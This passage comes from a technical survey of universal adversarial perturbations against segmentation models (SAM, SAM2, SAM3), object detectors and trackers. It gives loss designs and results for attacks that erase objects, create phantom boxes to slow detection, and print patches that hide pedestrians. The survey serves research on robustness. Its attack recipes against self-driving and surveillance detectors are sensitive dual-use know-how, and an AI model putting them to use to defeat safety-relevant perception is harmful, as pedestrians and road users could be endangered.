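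Earlier work had found that SAM relies more on texture than on shape, so Zhou and colleagues added another loss that targets texture. They split each image into coarse structure and fine detail with a wavelet transform, and the loss rewards large changes in the fine detail and penalises changes in the coarse structure. Adding this loss made the perturbation work better on datasets other than the one used to compute it.

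They computed each perturbation with a budget of 10 on only 100 images and tested it on 2,000 others. The table gives SAM's mIoU when both sets come from the same dataset.

| Dataset | Point prompts, clean | Point prompts, attacked | Box prompts, clean | Box prompts, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADE20K | 65.4% | 0.4% | 74.6% | 4.9% |
| MS-COCO | 62.8% | 1.2% | 79.0% | 3.0% |
| Cityscapes | 50.7% | 0.1% | 64.6% | 0.3% |
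| SA-1B | 77.2% | 0.1% | 89.4% | 5.2% |

The choice of surrogate data matters more when its images are all alike. With point prompts, a perturbation computed on Cityscapes, which has only street scenes, left SAM with 22% on MS-COCO. One computed on SA-1B, the varied dataset Meta trained SAM on, left it with less than 1% on all four datasets.

The attack's strength also depends on the type of prompt used to compute the perturbation. Perturbations computed with boxes lowered the score for point prompts by 55 percentage points on average, from a clean average of 64%. Those computed with points lowered the score for box prompts by only 37, from a clean average of 77%. Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to boxes giving more complete information about an object. Mixing five random points with five random boxes removes most of this weakness, since the resulting perturbations left a score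 of about 3% with box prompts, much like those computed with boxes alone. An attacker therefore doesn't need to know whether the user will indicate an object with points or boxes, provided that the optimisation includes both. The attack improved with up to ten random prompts and then grew weaker, perhaps because many merged masks contain redundant information.

These results are for SAM's smaller encoder. With a larger encoder, the attack lowered mIoU by 24 to 49 points for point prompts and by 44 to 67 for boxes, which is still serious but no longer close to total failure. Older universal attacks hardly worked even on the smaller encoder. For example, an adaptation of the original 2016 algorithm lowered mIoU by at most 8 points.

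### A memory of earlier frames

DarkSAM is much less effective against SAM2 than against SAM. *Vanish into Thin Air* reports that, on two video datasets, DarkSAM lowered SAM's score by 98% of its original value and SAM2's by only 22%.

The paper offers two reasons. The first is that SAM2 keeps the prompt from the first frame and uses it to guide all later ones. A DarkSAM perturbation computed on the first frame and added to the whole video did little damage, even when the perturbation budget rose from 10 to 32. The second is that SAM2 also draws on a memory bank of earlier frames. When only a single frame in the middle of a video was altered, these memories largely preserved that frame's mask, but disturbing the earlier frames visibly damaged it.

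These observations about memory come from example videos, and another result in the same paper suggests that memory is only part of the explanation. The paper also recomputes DarkSAM on SAM2 and tests it on single frames, where the model has no earlier frames to remember. SAM2 still scored about 61% with point prompts, compared with 59% on videos. Something other than memory must protect it there, and the paper mentions its newer architecture and more diverse training data. DarkSAM's loss may also be poorly suited to SAM2. UAPGD, an older method that lowered SAM's score by at most 12 points in the DarkSAM experiments, lowered SAM2's scores more than DarkSAM did on all three video datasets with point prompts.

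The attack that the paper proposes, UAP-SAM2, relies less on the masks and more on the image encoder. To cover unknown prompts, the attacker divides each frame into 256 regions and places a random prompt in each. The loss has three terms:

- The semantic confusion term pushes object pixels towards the background. Unlike DarkSAM, it leaves the background as background and reinforces it.
- The feature shift term moves the encoder's features for the altered frame away from those of the clean frame and towards those of frames from other videos. For the clean frame it uses an average over several randomly modified copies, so that the perturbation doesn't depend on incidental details.
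- The memory misalignment term makes the features of neighbouring altered frames as different from each other as possible, so that what the memory bank holds no longer fits the current frame.

The last of these is an unusual goal for a universal perturbation, because the attacker adds exactly the same signal to every frame. Any growing difference between frames has to come from how the encoder's response to that signal varies with the underlying image. The approach seems to work to some degree: the paper reports an "avalanche effect", in which the features drift further from those of the first frame as the video goes on. Removing any single term from the attack never improved it.

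SAM2 scores more than 76% on average without an attack. At a budget of 10, UAP-SAM2 perturbations computed with point prompts reduced the smallest SAM2 model's score to between 34% and 42% on the three video datasets, and those computed with box prompts reduced it to between 45% and 49%. DarkSAM was clearly less effective, leaving scores of 52% to 68% in the tests with points. However, UAP-SAM2 was much less successful against SAM2 than DarkSAM was against SAM, because the model still recovers a good part of many objects.

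Memory can also spread the effect of a perturbation to later, clean frames. Wang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Universal Concept Disruption for SAM3 Image Segmentation*, added a perturbation computed on still images to the beginning of 15-frame videos and scored only the clean frames that followed. Altering just the first frame lowered SAM3's AP on the remaining 14 by 4 points. Altering the first 14 lowered it on the last frame by 10 points, from 53.9% to 43.6%. The memory therefore reduces the effect of one altered frame among clean ones, but after many altered frames it makes the results on a clean frame worse. Filtering out objects with unstable tracks cut the 10-point loss to about 1 point, but it also lowered AP on unaltered videos from 53.9% to 38.3%, a larger loss than the one it prevented.

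### Making the named concept disappear

SAM3's presence gate looks like a weak point, since a single number can remove every mask. Two attacks from 2026 target it in different ways.

Zhou and colleagues call their attack AdvPCS, after the task of promptable concept segmentation. They noticed that earlier attacks damaged SAM3's masks most when they also lowered the detector's confidence that the object was present. AdvPCS therefore lowers that confidence directly, for text, point and box prompts at once.

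The attacker searches for the hardest prompts among several rewordings of the noun phrase by a language model, points at the left, centre and right of the object, and boxes at normal size and enlarged by 15% and 30%. At each step, the attacker optimises against the prompt of each type that gives the highest confidence.

The central part of the loss is

$$\sum_{j\,\in\,\{\text{text},\,\text{point},\,\text{box}\}}\Big(\|r^{j}-\tau\|^2+\lambda_j\|z^{j}-\tau\|^2\Big)$$

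where $r^j$ is the raw presence score for the whole frame under prompt type $j$, and $z^j$ contains the raw scores of the individual candidates. The target $\tau$ is about −4.6, which corresponds to a probability of 1%. Boxes resisted the attack most, so their candidate scores get a weight $\lambda_j$ of 5, and the others get 1. An extra term keeps the candidates' probabilities similar across the three prompt types, to stop the perturbation from specialising in one.

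For video, UAP-SAM2's memory term compares neighbouring altered frames with each other. AdvPCS instead looks at how the tracker's stored features change from one frame to the next, and makes this change point in a different direction from the corresponding change in the clean video. It does the same with the "object pointer", a vector that represents the tracked object. The tracker's memory then drifts away from what happened in the scene, which causes errors in later masks.

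On videos from SA-CO, the dataset released with SAM3, the average mIoU with text prompts fell from 70.2% to 4.6%. This average covers three models, and they did not fail equally:

| Model | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| SAM3 | 68.5% | 0.0% |
| SAM3.1 | 68.7% | 1.3% |
| EfficientSAM3 | 73.5% | 12.5% |

Zhou and colleagues tested point and box prompts on three datasets that they had not used to compute the perturbation, which makes this a harder test of the attack. With one point per object, SAM3 scored only 6% to 8% on video under attack. With a box, it scored 25% to 41%, and SAM3.1 scored 43% to 61%. On single images, SAM3 scored only 4% to 8% with boxes. A box in a video was therefore the best protection in these experiments, probably because it marks where the object is and the tracker can then follow the object without finding it again. Adding points helped less. Going from one point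 to five raised SAM3's average score under attack from 7% to 20%, and its clean score from 75% to 83%.

Wang and colleagues developed Universal Concept Disruption (UCD), which uses only noun phrases and still images. They compute one perturbation from 100 images, each with up to four phrases naming something in it. Their loss penalises the final product $s_i$ for the ten highest-scoring candidates. It also shrinks the masks of the top three and reduces their overlap with the clean masks, so that a candidate that still passes the cut-off covers the wrong area. A fourth term makes the encoder's features differ as much as possible from those of the clean image.

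At a perturbation budget of 8, SAM3's average mask AP over five datasets fell from 59.4% to 18.7%. The same perturbation, applied to SAM3.1 without recomputation, lowered AP from 45.8% to 13.7%. Wang and colleagues used the attack only to hide objects that were present and did not try to make SAM3 find objects that weren't there.

Using more phrases per image made the attack much stronger. AP fell to 46.0% with one phrase per image, 37.2% with two and 24.9% with three. With four phrases shuffled at random among the images, so that most no longer described the picture, AP still fell to 27.7%. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from using many different phrases, and a smaller part from using phrases that fit the image.

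The gate turned out to be less of a weak point than its design suggests. Wang and colleagues compared three versions of the score term:

| What the score term lowers | Mask AP under attack |
|---|---|
| Presence only | 57.3% |
| Candidates' match scores only | 37.5% |
| The product of the two | 18.7% |

Attacking presence alone achieved almost nothing. One likely reason is that the score is the product of the match and presence probabilities, so lowering only one may leave it above the cut-off. For example, a candidate with a match probability of 0.9 and a presence probability of 0.95 has a score of 0.86. Lowering only presence to 0.6 reduces the score to 0.54, and lowering only the match probability to 0.6 reduces it to 0.57, so the mask survives a cut-off of 0.5 in both cases. Lowering both to 0.6 reduces the score to 0.36, and the mask disappears. Lowering presence also scales down all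 candidates for a phrase equally, so their order, on which AP depends, doesn't change until they reach the cut-off. The paper doesn't specify whether the other loss terms stayed in place for these runs, so the comparison can't show exactly how much each component contributes.

Two further results suggest that most of the damage comes through the shared image encoder, which SAM already had, and that targeting the gated score adds to it. Removing the term that disturbs the encoder's features weakened UCD more than removing any other term. GRAT, an earlier attack designed for the original SAM and its derivatives, reached an AP of 21.8% under the same conditions, only 3 points behind UCD.

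### Two results that disagree

Both 2026 papers retrained UAP-SAM2 for SAM3 as a comparison, and they obtained very different results. Zhou and colleagues report that it lowered average mIoU on images from 81.7% to 11.6%. Wang and colleagues report that it barely lowered AP, from 59.4% to 56.8%. Their experiments differ in almost every respect:

| | Zhou and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
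| Budget | 10 | 8 |
| Data for the perturbation | 1,500 video frames from SA-CO | 100 images from LVIS and SACo-Silver |
| Length of optimisation | 15 passes, one frame at a time: about 22,500 updates | One pass, two updates per image: about 200 |
| Prompts in the test | Noun phrases, points and boxes | Noun phrases |
| Test images | Frames from four video datasets | Images from five segmentation datasets |
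| Score | mIoU | Mask AP |
| Result of the paper's own attack | 2.5% | 18.7% |

The figure for updates in the first column assumes one update each time the optimisation visits a frame.

The choice of score can't explain the gap. Even at its most lenient threshold, COCO-style AP requires an overlap of 0.5. If the average overlap is 11.6%, at most about 23% of objects can reach 0.5, and only if the rest have no overlap. AP can't exceed the share of objects found, so it would also be at most about 23%, at least when every object counts equally. An AP of 56.8% is well above that limit, so the model still works.

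The use of noun phrases as test prompts doesn't explain it either. UAP-SAM2 was designed for points and boxes, but in the video tests by Zhou and colleagues it did best with text prompts, reducing SAM3's mIoU on SA-CO from 68.5% to 1.2%.

One of the teams may have adapted UAP-SAM2 incorrectly. The AdvPCS team knew the method better, since Ziqi Zhou is the first author of both *Vanish into Thin Air* and the AdvPCS paper, but neither team had much reason to tune a method that competed with its own new attack. However, S-RA, another attack originally made for SAM, shows the same pattern. It lowered SAM3's video mIoU from 77.7% to 40.0% in one paper, but lowered AP by only 1 point in the other. DarkSAM had little effect in either. Because two methods show the same pattern, a general difference in the set-up is a better explanation than a mistake with one of them.

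This leaves the budget, the amount of optimisation and the data used for it. The budget could matter more than the small step from 8 to 10 suggests. In the UCD experiments, AP was 56.7% at a budget of 4 and 18.7% at 8, so an attack can go from nearly harmless to severe within a narrow range, and UAP-SAM2 might do so at a slightly higher budget. However, Zhou and colleagues report that AdvPCS already does serious damage at a budget of 4 after their much longer optimisation, and *Vanish into Thin Air* reports an average loss of 33% for UAP-SAM2 against SAM2 at that budget.

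The number of updates is the more likely cause. It differs by a factor of more than 100, and one result in the UCD paper suggests that 200 updates are not always enough. As a defence, Wang and colleagues retrained SAM3's detection layers on a mixture of clean and altered images. The old perturbation still lowered AP from 60.6% to 20.8%, but a new one computed against the retrained model lowered it only to 32.3%. A perturbation optimised for the retrained model should work at least as well as a reused one, so the new optimisation evidently stopped short of the best solution. UCD and GRAT reach a strong perturbation quickly on the original model, while UAP-SAM2 and S-RA may need far longer.

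The finding that UAP-SAM2 barely affects SAM3 therefore applies only to a brief optimisation at a budget of 8, and should not count as evidence that SAM3 resists the attack. The low score for UAP-SAM2 in the other paper also comes from a single team's experiments. Running the attack at a budget of 8 for 15 passes over the larger dataset, and again at a budget of 10 for 200 updates, would distinguish between the two remaining explanations. Neither paper tests AdvPCS against UCD, and their headline figures of 4.6% and 18.7% don't show which is stronger because they come from different scores, budgets and amounts of computation.

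## Object detectors on single images

Like SAM3, ordinary object detectors score many candidates and keep those above a cut-off, but they recognise a fixed list of classes and draw boxes instead of masks. An attacker can try to push every candidate's score below the cut-off, so that the detector detects nothing, or push the scores of thousands of false candidates above it.

### From an image to a list of boxes

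YOLO, a widely used family of detectors, divides the image into coarse and fine grids and predicts several candidate boxes for each cell. An 80 by 80 grid with three boxes per cell, for example, gives 19,200 candidates. The number of candidates depends only on the size of the image, so an image of an empty road produces as many as an equally large image of a crowded one.

Each candidate $c$ has coordinates, an objectness score $o_c$ (the estimated probability that the box contains any object at all) and a score $p_{c,k}$ for every class $k$. As Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues (2022) explain in *Phantom Sponges*, YOLO keeps a candidate only if

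$$o_c\cdot\max_k p_{c,k} > T_{\text{conf}}$$

A common default for the threshold $T_{\text{conf}}$ is 0.25.

Several candidates usually remain for the same object, and non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes the duplicates. It keeps the most confident box and discards every other box whose overlap (IoU) with it exceeds a second threshold, such as 0.45. It repeats this with the most confident remaining box until it has kept or discarded every box. Suppose three heavily overlapping boxes on one pedestrian have confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and a box on a car has 0.7. NMS keeps the 0.9 box, discards the other two on the pedestrian, and then keeps the box on the car.

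Two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN first propose regions that might contain something and then classify each region. They use NMS too.

A perturbation can change the objectness, class scores and coordinates. It can affect NMS only through these numbers, because NMS is a fixed rule. *TOG* (Chow, Liu and colleagues, 2020) derives three attacks from the detector's training loss. Training adjusts the model to lower this loss, while the attacker keeps the model fixed and changes the image. To make objects vanish, the attacker lowers the loss for an empty list of objects. To mislabel them, the attacker lowers the loss for the original boxes with wrong classes. To fabricate objects, the attacker raises the loss for the original detections, which produces many false boxes.

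*Adversarial Vulnerability of Temporal Feature Networks for Object Detection* (2022) describes an attempt to hide objects with universal noise that raised the loss. The noise made the detector find objects that did not exist, apparently because creating features that resemble objects raised the loss more easily than removing real ones. Lowering the loss for an empty label did suppress the objects.

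Mislabelling suits a universal perturbation poorly, because the objects differ in size, colour and position from image to image. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Object-fabrication Targeted Attack for Object Detection*, therefore plant a chosen object in any picture, even an empty one. They use a guide image that shows such an object, for instance a cat, and minimise

$$\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i=1}^{F}\big|w_i\,(v_i^{\text{adv}}-v_i^{\text{g}})\big|^2$$

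Here $v_i^{\text{adv}}$ and $v_i^{\text{g}}$ are the $i$-th of the detector's $F$ feature maps, each with $H \times W$ values, for the altered image and the guide image. The weights $w_i$ are large in feature maps that raise the detector's confidence in "cat", and at positions where these maps respond strongly, so the sofa behind the cat should hardly affect the result. The guide image never changes, so the target can be the same false object in the same place every time.

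### Erasing every box

Suppressing every detection in an image is harder than changing one label. Suppose 20 candidate boxes pass the threshold in every image, and a perturbation suppresses each one independently with probability 0.95. All 20 disappear in only $0.95^{20}\approx 36\%$ of images, whereas a classifier with one label to change would fail in 95%. To remove every box in 95% of images, the attacker would have to suppress each one with probability 99.7%.

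Real candidate boxes aren't independent. Boxes on the same object share features and tend to disappear together, which helps the attacker. But duplicates also make the attack harder, because if the perturbation removes only the highest-scoring box on a pedestrian, NMS keeps another that it would otherwise have discarded. If the 20 boxes in the example belong to four pedestrians with five boxes each, and the boxes disappear independently, each pedestrian disappears with probability $0.95^5\approx 77\%$.

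*Universal adversarial perturbations against object detection* (Li, Zhang and Huang, 2021) presents Universal Dense Object Suppression (U-DOS), an algorithm that attacks all detections at once. *Resilience of Autonomous Vehicle Object Category Detection to Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Teli and Oh, 2021) calls it the first of its kind, although Wu, Huang and Gao (2019) had already published *G-UAP*, a universal attack on detectors that use region proposals.

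Like the original 2016 algorithm for classifiers, U-DOS goes through the training images one by one. For each image $I_i$ it looks for an addition $v_i$ to the current universal perturbation $v$ that leaves the detector with nothing to report. The original loss lowers the probabilities of the object classes and raises that of a "background" class. Teli and Oh dropped the background part, because not every detector has such a class, and kept

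$$\mathcal F(I_i,v,v_i)=\sum_{r\in\mathcal R}P_{\text{obj}}(r\mid I_i+v+v_i)$$

where $\mathcal R$ is the set of detections that remain on the altered image, and $P_{\text{obj}}$ is the probability of the most likely class for a detection. If three detections remain with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the loss is 2.4. Once the first has gone, the loss is 1.5 and the optimisation can concentrate on the other two, much as Metzen and colleagues' cut-off ignores pixels that already have the wanted label.

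The addition starts at zero, and the algorithm repeatedly updates it with step size $\alpha$:

$$v_i\;\leftarrow\;v_i-\alpha\,\nabla_{v_i}\Big(\mathcal F(I_i,v,v_i)+\|v+v_i\|\Big)$$

The second term in the brackets keeps the combined signal small.

U-DOS has two measures of success. The image-level blind degree is the share of images in which the detector still finds at least one object, and the instance-level blind degree is the average number of objects it still finds per image. Despite the names, lower values mean a more successful attack. If each of the 20 boxes in the invented example were a separate object, the instance-level figure would be 1, which looks close to complete success. The image-level figure would be 64%, so most images would still set off an alarm that reacts to any detection.

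Chow and colleagues also made a universal version of their vanishing attack. For each training image, they found a perturbation that made objects disappear, added it to the universal one and clipped the result. They used 12,800 images and a budget of about 8 on the 0 to 255 scale. The scores below are mean average precision (mAP), AP averaged over the classes. SSD is another one-stage detector, used here with inputs of 300 by 300 or 512 by 512 pixels.

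| Detector and test data | Clean | Input-specific vanishing attack | Universal vanishing attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 (Darknet53), VOC | 83.4% | 0.3% | 14.2% |
| YOLOv3 (MobileNetV1), VOC | 72.5% | 0.6% | 20.4% |
| SSD300, VOC | 78.1% | 5.6% | 31.8% |
| SSD512, VOC | 79.8% | 9.9% | 46.2% |
| YOLOv3 (Darknet53), COCO | 54.9% | 0.5% | 12.7% |

The universal perturbation is weaker than input-specific ones in every case. It left YOLOv3 with about a sixth of its original score on VOC, but SSD512 kept more than half. But it is faster to apply. On the MobileNet version of YOLOv3, adding it to an image took 0.0014 seconds, while computing an input-specific perturbation took 0.37 seconds. Computing the universal perturbation beforehand took eight hours.

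The results in the table are white-box in the usual sense, because Chow and colleagues computed a separate perturbation on each detector. They call the universal attack black-box because the attacker needs no access to the detector when applying the perturbation.

An attacker can considerably degrade a detector without using gradients. *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018) tests YOLOv3 on patterns such as Perlin noise, which is used in computer graphics to imitate natural textures. Three quarters of the Perlin patterns at least halved the detector's mAP. In some cases precision rose while recall fell, so the noise was probably masking objects rather than causing false detections.

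### Which categories resist

Teli and Oh used their simplified loss to compare five categories that matter to a self-driving car. They attacked a Faster R-CNN detector with a separate perturbation for each category, and each acted only on the boxes assigned to its category. They took images from the detector's training set and removed any in which it had already missed every object of the category, so that its ordinary failures wouldn't count as successes of the attack.

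They ranked the categories first by increasing the perturbation size and then by increasing the number of passes over the images.

| What increased | Measure | From most to least resistant |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the perturbation | Both blind degrees | Person, car, traffic light, truck, stop sign |
| Passes over the images | Image-level | Person, stop sign, car, traffic light, truck |
| Passes over the images | Instance-level | Person, car, traffic light, stop sign, truck |

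People were always the category most resistant to the attack. At perturbation sizes that Teli and Oh consider imperceptible, the attack removed detections of every other category from most images. The ranking of the other categories is less certain, since stop signs moved from last place to second.

They leave the reasons to future work, but one may be the amount of training data for each category. By their count, COCO has 64,115 training samples with people, 12,251 with cars, 6,127 with trucks, 4,139 with traffic lights and 1,734 with stop signs. This order matches the first row of the table, except that trucks and traffic lights are swapped. A detector that has seen more varied examples may learn features that are harder to disturb, though five categories are too few to establish this.

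The number of objects per image could also explain part of the ranking. A street scene may contain ten people but rarely more than one or two stop signs, and an image counts as blinded only when the detector no longer finds any of them. The instance-level measure has the same problem, because it counts the remaining detections without dividing by the original number. Comparing only images with one object each would separate the two explanations.

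The confidence threshold also affects how these results apply to a real system. Teli and Oh counted only detections with a confidence above 0.7, so a pedestrian detected with a confidence of 0.6 counts as erased, even though a system with the 0.25 threshold would report that pedestrian.

### Flooding the detector with false boxes

Shapira and colleagues attack the detector's speed. YOLO's network performs the same computations for every image of a given size, but the time NMS needs depends on how many boxes reach it. Their universal perturbation slows NMS by creating thousands of "phantom" objects. It is also designed to preserve the detections of real objects, so that the attack goes unnoticed for longer.

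In the worst case for NMS, no two boxes overlap enough for it to discard either. Each round then removes only one box from the candidate list, the one it keeps, so $n$ boxes require $(n-1)+(n-2)+\dots+1=n(n-1)/2$ comparisons. Shapira and colleagues describe the running time as factorial, but the procedure they describe is quadratic. It makes 3,160 comparisons for 80 boxes and about 40 million for 9,000.

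The attack minimises the average over images of

$$\lambda_1\,\ell_{\text{objects}}+\lambda_2\,\ell_{\text{area}}+\lambda_3\,\ell_{\text{IoU}},\qquad \lambda_3=1-\lambda_1$$

- $\ell_{\text{objects}}$ adds up how far each rejected candidate falls short of the confidence threshold for a chosen class, here cars, and divides the sum by the number of all candidates. A candidate with a confidence of 0.05 adds 0.20 to the sum, and one that has passed 0.25 adds nothing.
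- $\ell_{\text{area}}$ is the average area of the boxes that reach NMS. Smaller boxes overlap less, so NMS discards fewer of them in each round.
- $\ell_{\text{IoU}}$ compares the final boxes before and after the attack. For each original box, it is 1 minus the best overlap with any box on the altered image.

The resulting patterns look like thousands of tiny cars. Shapira and colleagues computed each perturbation on 1,500 images and tested it on 500 others with the small version of YOLOv5.

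| Test data | Perturbation | Boxes reaching NMS | NMS time | Original objects still found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDD, driving scenes | None | 80 | 2.2 ms | 100% |
| BDD, driving scenes | $\lambda_1=0.6$, budget 30 | 9,000 | 13 ms | 77% |
| BDD, driving scenes | $\lambda_1=1$, budget 70 | 19,200 | 37.1 ms | 18% |
| VOC, everyday photographs | None | 50 | 2.2 ms | 100% |
| VOC, everyday photographs | $\lambda_1=0.6$, budget 30 | 3,000 | 5.4 ms | 72% |
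| VOC, everyday photographs | $\lambda_1=1$, budget 70 | 18,200 | 32.6 ms | 3.7% |

These budgets limit the $\ell_2$ norm of the whole perturbation. If the images have 640 by 640 pixels and values from 0 to 1, as is usual for YOLOv5, a norm of 30 corresponds to a typical change of about 7 on the 0 to 255 scale, and 70 to about 16. The change can be much larger in parts of the image. Random noise of the same strength added no work for NMS and made it slightly faster.

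The measured times rise far more slowly than the worst case, probably because many phantom boxes still overlap and processors make many comparisons at once. On 15 driving videos of 500 frames each, the stronger perturbation still raised the average processing time per video from 12.3 to 31 seconds, cutting the rate from about 40 to 16 frames per second. This is an increase of about 150%, to two and a half times the original time, although Shapira and colleagues report it as a 251% increase.

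This perturbation is not designed to preserve the real objects, and on BDD it hid 82% of them. The version that preserves 77% of them raised the total time per image by only 45%, which would reduce 40 frames per second to about 28. An attacker therefore has to choose between a large delay and a detector that still seems to work.

Driving scenes make this compromise easier because cars and pedestrians usually appear near the middle of the picture. When the loss rewards preserving them, the perturbation adds phantoms towards the sides. In everyday photographs, objects can appear anywhere, and the same settings produced only a third as many boxes.

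The delay doesn't transfer between models. The stronger perturbation, computed on YOLOv5, left NMS with only about 10 boxes on YOLOv3 and 5 on YOLOv4, so neither became slower. However, the two models found only 10% and 5% of the original objects. The perturbation thus damaged detection without causing the intended delay, much as Metzen and colleagues' perturbation for a fixed map ruined PSPNet's output without imposing the map. A perturbation computed on all three models produced 11,800 to 14,500 boxes on each, but an attacker would need to include the target model in the set.

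Shapira and colleagues consider two simple defences inadequate. A time limit would interrupt detection, which would also help an attacker trying to disrupt the system, and a limit on the number of boxes might discard real objects. Keeping only the most confident boxes may work better than they suggest, at least against this attack. Their loss stops rewarding a phantom box once its confidence passes 0.25, so many phantoms should rank below clearly visible objects. An attacker who knew about the limit could change the loss to raise the phantoms' confidence further.

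Some detectors, such as DETR, learn to output each object once, so they don't need NMS. This attack can't slow them down, because the network itself does the same amount of computation for every image. Shapira and colleagues also tried to slow YOLO's network directly with an earlier method that increases the number of non-zero activations, but this failed because most activations were already non-zero. Removing NMS should therefore prevent the delay, but it doesn't stop a perturbation from erasing objects or creating false ones.

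### Printed patches that hide a person

*A Human-in-the-Middle Attack against Object Detection Systems* (Wu, Rowlands and Wahlström, 2022) proposes a hardware device that adds a perturbation to the full image by injecting it into the image data on its way to the detector. A printed patch needs no such device, because the attacker can wear it. The patch covers only a small area, but within that area the pixel changes need not be small, and the pattern can use any colour the printer can produce.

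*Adversarial Vulnerability of Temporal Feature Networks for Object Detection* compares the two on the same car detector, which combines features from successive frames. The table shows the AP for cars in driving scenes. The training data for the second and third detectors included altered images.

| Detector | No attack | Universal patch | Universal noise, budget 5 | Universal noise, budget 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
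| Ordinary training | 73.2% | 6.2% | 9.0% | 0.2% |
| Trained against patches | 74.0% | 61.9% | 27.7% | 27.7% |
| Trained against noise of budget 5 | 72.2% | 3.5% | 71.9% | 68.2% |

The patch did about as much damage as faint noise over the whole image. Training against one attack helped little against the other, and the detector that noise barely affected after training was slightly more vulnerable to the patch than it had been before training. A defender who tests only one type of perturbation can therefore badly misjudge how safe a detector is.

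Other patches have been much less effective. In *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection* (2019), universal patches against YOLOv2 lowered AP on driving scenes from 59.0% to 31.8% for cars and from 51.7% to 34.2% for people. The paper also finds that a second model can recognise such patches by their fine detail, but an attacker can fool that model too by including it in the optimisation.

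Patches that hide people go back to Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé, who in 2019 used a printed cardboard sheet held in front of the body. Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, argue that such attacks lower only one score and leave the other parts of the detector free to compensate. Their method, TriPatch, combines three losses:

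- The first is the average confidence of the boxes labelled "person".
- The second is the overlap of these boxes with the real people, weighted by confidence, so that boxes the attack can't remove should at least be in the wrong place.
- The third is meant to disrupt NMS. It penalises overlap among the most confident boxes, multiplied by their confidences.

Minimising the third loss as written reduces the overlap between boxes, so non-maximum suppression (NMS) discards fewer of them, although Yan and colleagues say the loss makes boxes suppress each other. The loss may still help the attack because it also lowers the boxes' confidence scores. Removing any one of the three losses weakened the attack on YOLOv5.

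The following table compares TriPatch with the 2019 patch on INRIA, a set of pedestrian photographs. The scores are AP under attack, measured against the detector's own output on clean images, so the clean score is 100% by definition.

| Detector | 2019 cardboard patch | TriPatch |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 5.7% | 0.9% |
| YOLOv3 | 13.9% | 12.0% |
| YOLOv4 | 19.7% | 18.9% |
| YOLOv5 | 13.4% | 6.2% |
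| YOLOv8 | 16.2% | 7.4% |
| YOLOv9 | 15.8% | 7.0% |
| Faster R-CNN | 39.4% | 28.4% |

Compared with the old patch, TriPatch roughly halves the remaining AP on the newer YOLO models but is hardly better on YOLOv3 and YOLOv4. Combining several losses doesn't guarantee a strong attack. *Universal Physical Camouflage Attacks on Object Detectors* (2019) also attacks the region proposals, classes and boxes together, but it left AP at 49% to 64% in the same comparison. Its patterns are designed to pass as natural decoration, which probably weakens the attack, and the comparison comes from a team with a competing method.

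TriPatch transfers well between detectors in digital tests. The paper gives conflicting descriptions of which axis of its transfer table shows the attacked detector, but under either description, AP on INRIA was 45% or lower for every combination.

Yan and colleagues tested the attack physically by having volunteers wear printed 24 by 24 cm patches at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres from the camera, either facing it or turned by 30 degrees. They report high success rates, especially at 1 and 1.5 metres. But 1.5 metres is very close for a surveillance camera, and they ran only 20 trials for each combination of distance and angle. If 18 of 20 trials succeed, for example, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 99%.

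A flat patch also stops working when the camera can't see it. *Universal Multi-view Black-box Attack against Object Detectors via Layout Optimization* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by covering a 3D model of a vehicle with ordinary pictures, like graffiti. It searches, without using gradients, for the best number, size and position of the pictures. Over many viewpoints in simulation, this lowered the performance of four detectors by 74% on average.

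It is harder to make a patch work reliably on clothing, because clothing folds and moves. Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026) point out in *AdvSerial* that small changes in pose or camera angle can sharply reduce a patch's success, and that digital simulations don't reliably predict physical results. They repeat a pattern across a whole garment and optimise it on 3D models of people in many poses, viewed from above as a roadside camera would see them. An ordinary seam between two copies of the pattern can weaken the attack, so they place the seams where the detector's response is least sensitive to change.

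Huang and colleagues report that their attack succeeded 74.8% of the time against a YOLO detector in physical tests and lowered its average confidence from 84% to 39%. That average is still above the common threshold of 25%, so a system that accepts less certain detections might still detect many of the wearers. A surveillance system can also detect a wearer in any later frame, so Huang and colleagues optimise for long runs of missed detections.

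## Detection and tracking across video frames

A detector processes each video frame separately. It may find a car in one frame, miss it in the next and find it again in the third, and its output doesn't show that both boxes belong to the same car. A tracker links the boxes over time and estimates each object's path, which a self-driving car needs in order to predict where other road users are heading. The tracker also fills short gaps in the detections, so an attack that fools the detector may not fool the whole system.

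### How a tracker absorbs errors

The most common design is tracking by detection. The tracker stores a position and a velocity for each object. It uses a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating motion from noisy measurements, to predict the object's box in the next frame. It then matches the predicted boxes with the detected ones, usually by overlap, and uses each match to correct the object's estimated position and velocity.

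*Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) gives the recommended rules for starting and ending a track at 30 frames per second. The tracker starts a track only after the detector finds the object in 6 consecutive frames, and deletes it only after 60 frames without a matching box. A single false box therefore never becomes a track, and after a single miss the tracker keeps following the predicted path.

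An attack that erases boxes has to succeed in 60 successive frames to delete an existing track. Jia and colleagues put the required success rate above 98%, since 59 frames out of 60 are not enough, and they know of no attack that comes close. If the frames were independent, even an attack with a 98% success rate per frame would have only a $0.98^{60}\approx30\%$ chance of succeeding in all 60.

A universal perturbation has a much easier task if it is already present when the object comes into view, because it only has to prevent six detections in a row. If it hides the object in 80% of frames, again independently, the tracker has about a 1.5% chance of starting a track within ten seconds. Successive frames look alike, so detections probably cluster and the real chance is higher, but hiding the object in fewer than 98% of frames is clearly enough. A fixed pattern may also create false boxes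 in nearly the same places in every frame, and these can last the six frames needed to start a track.

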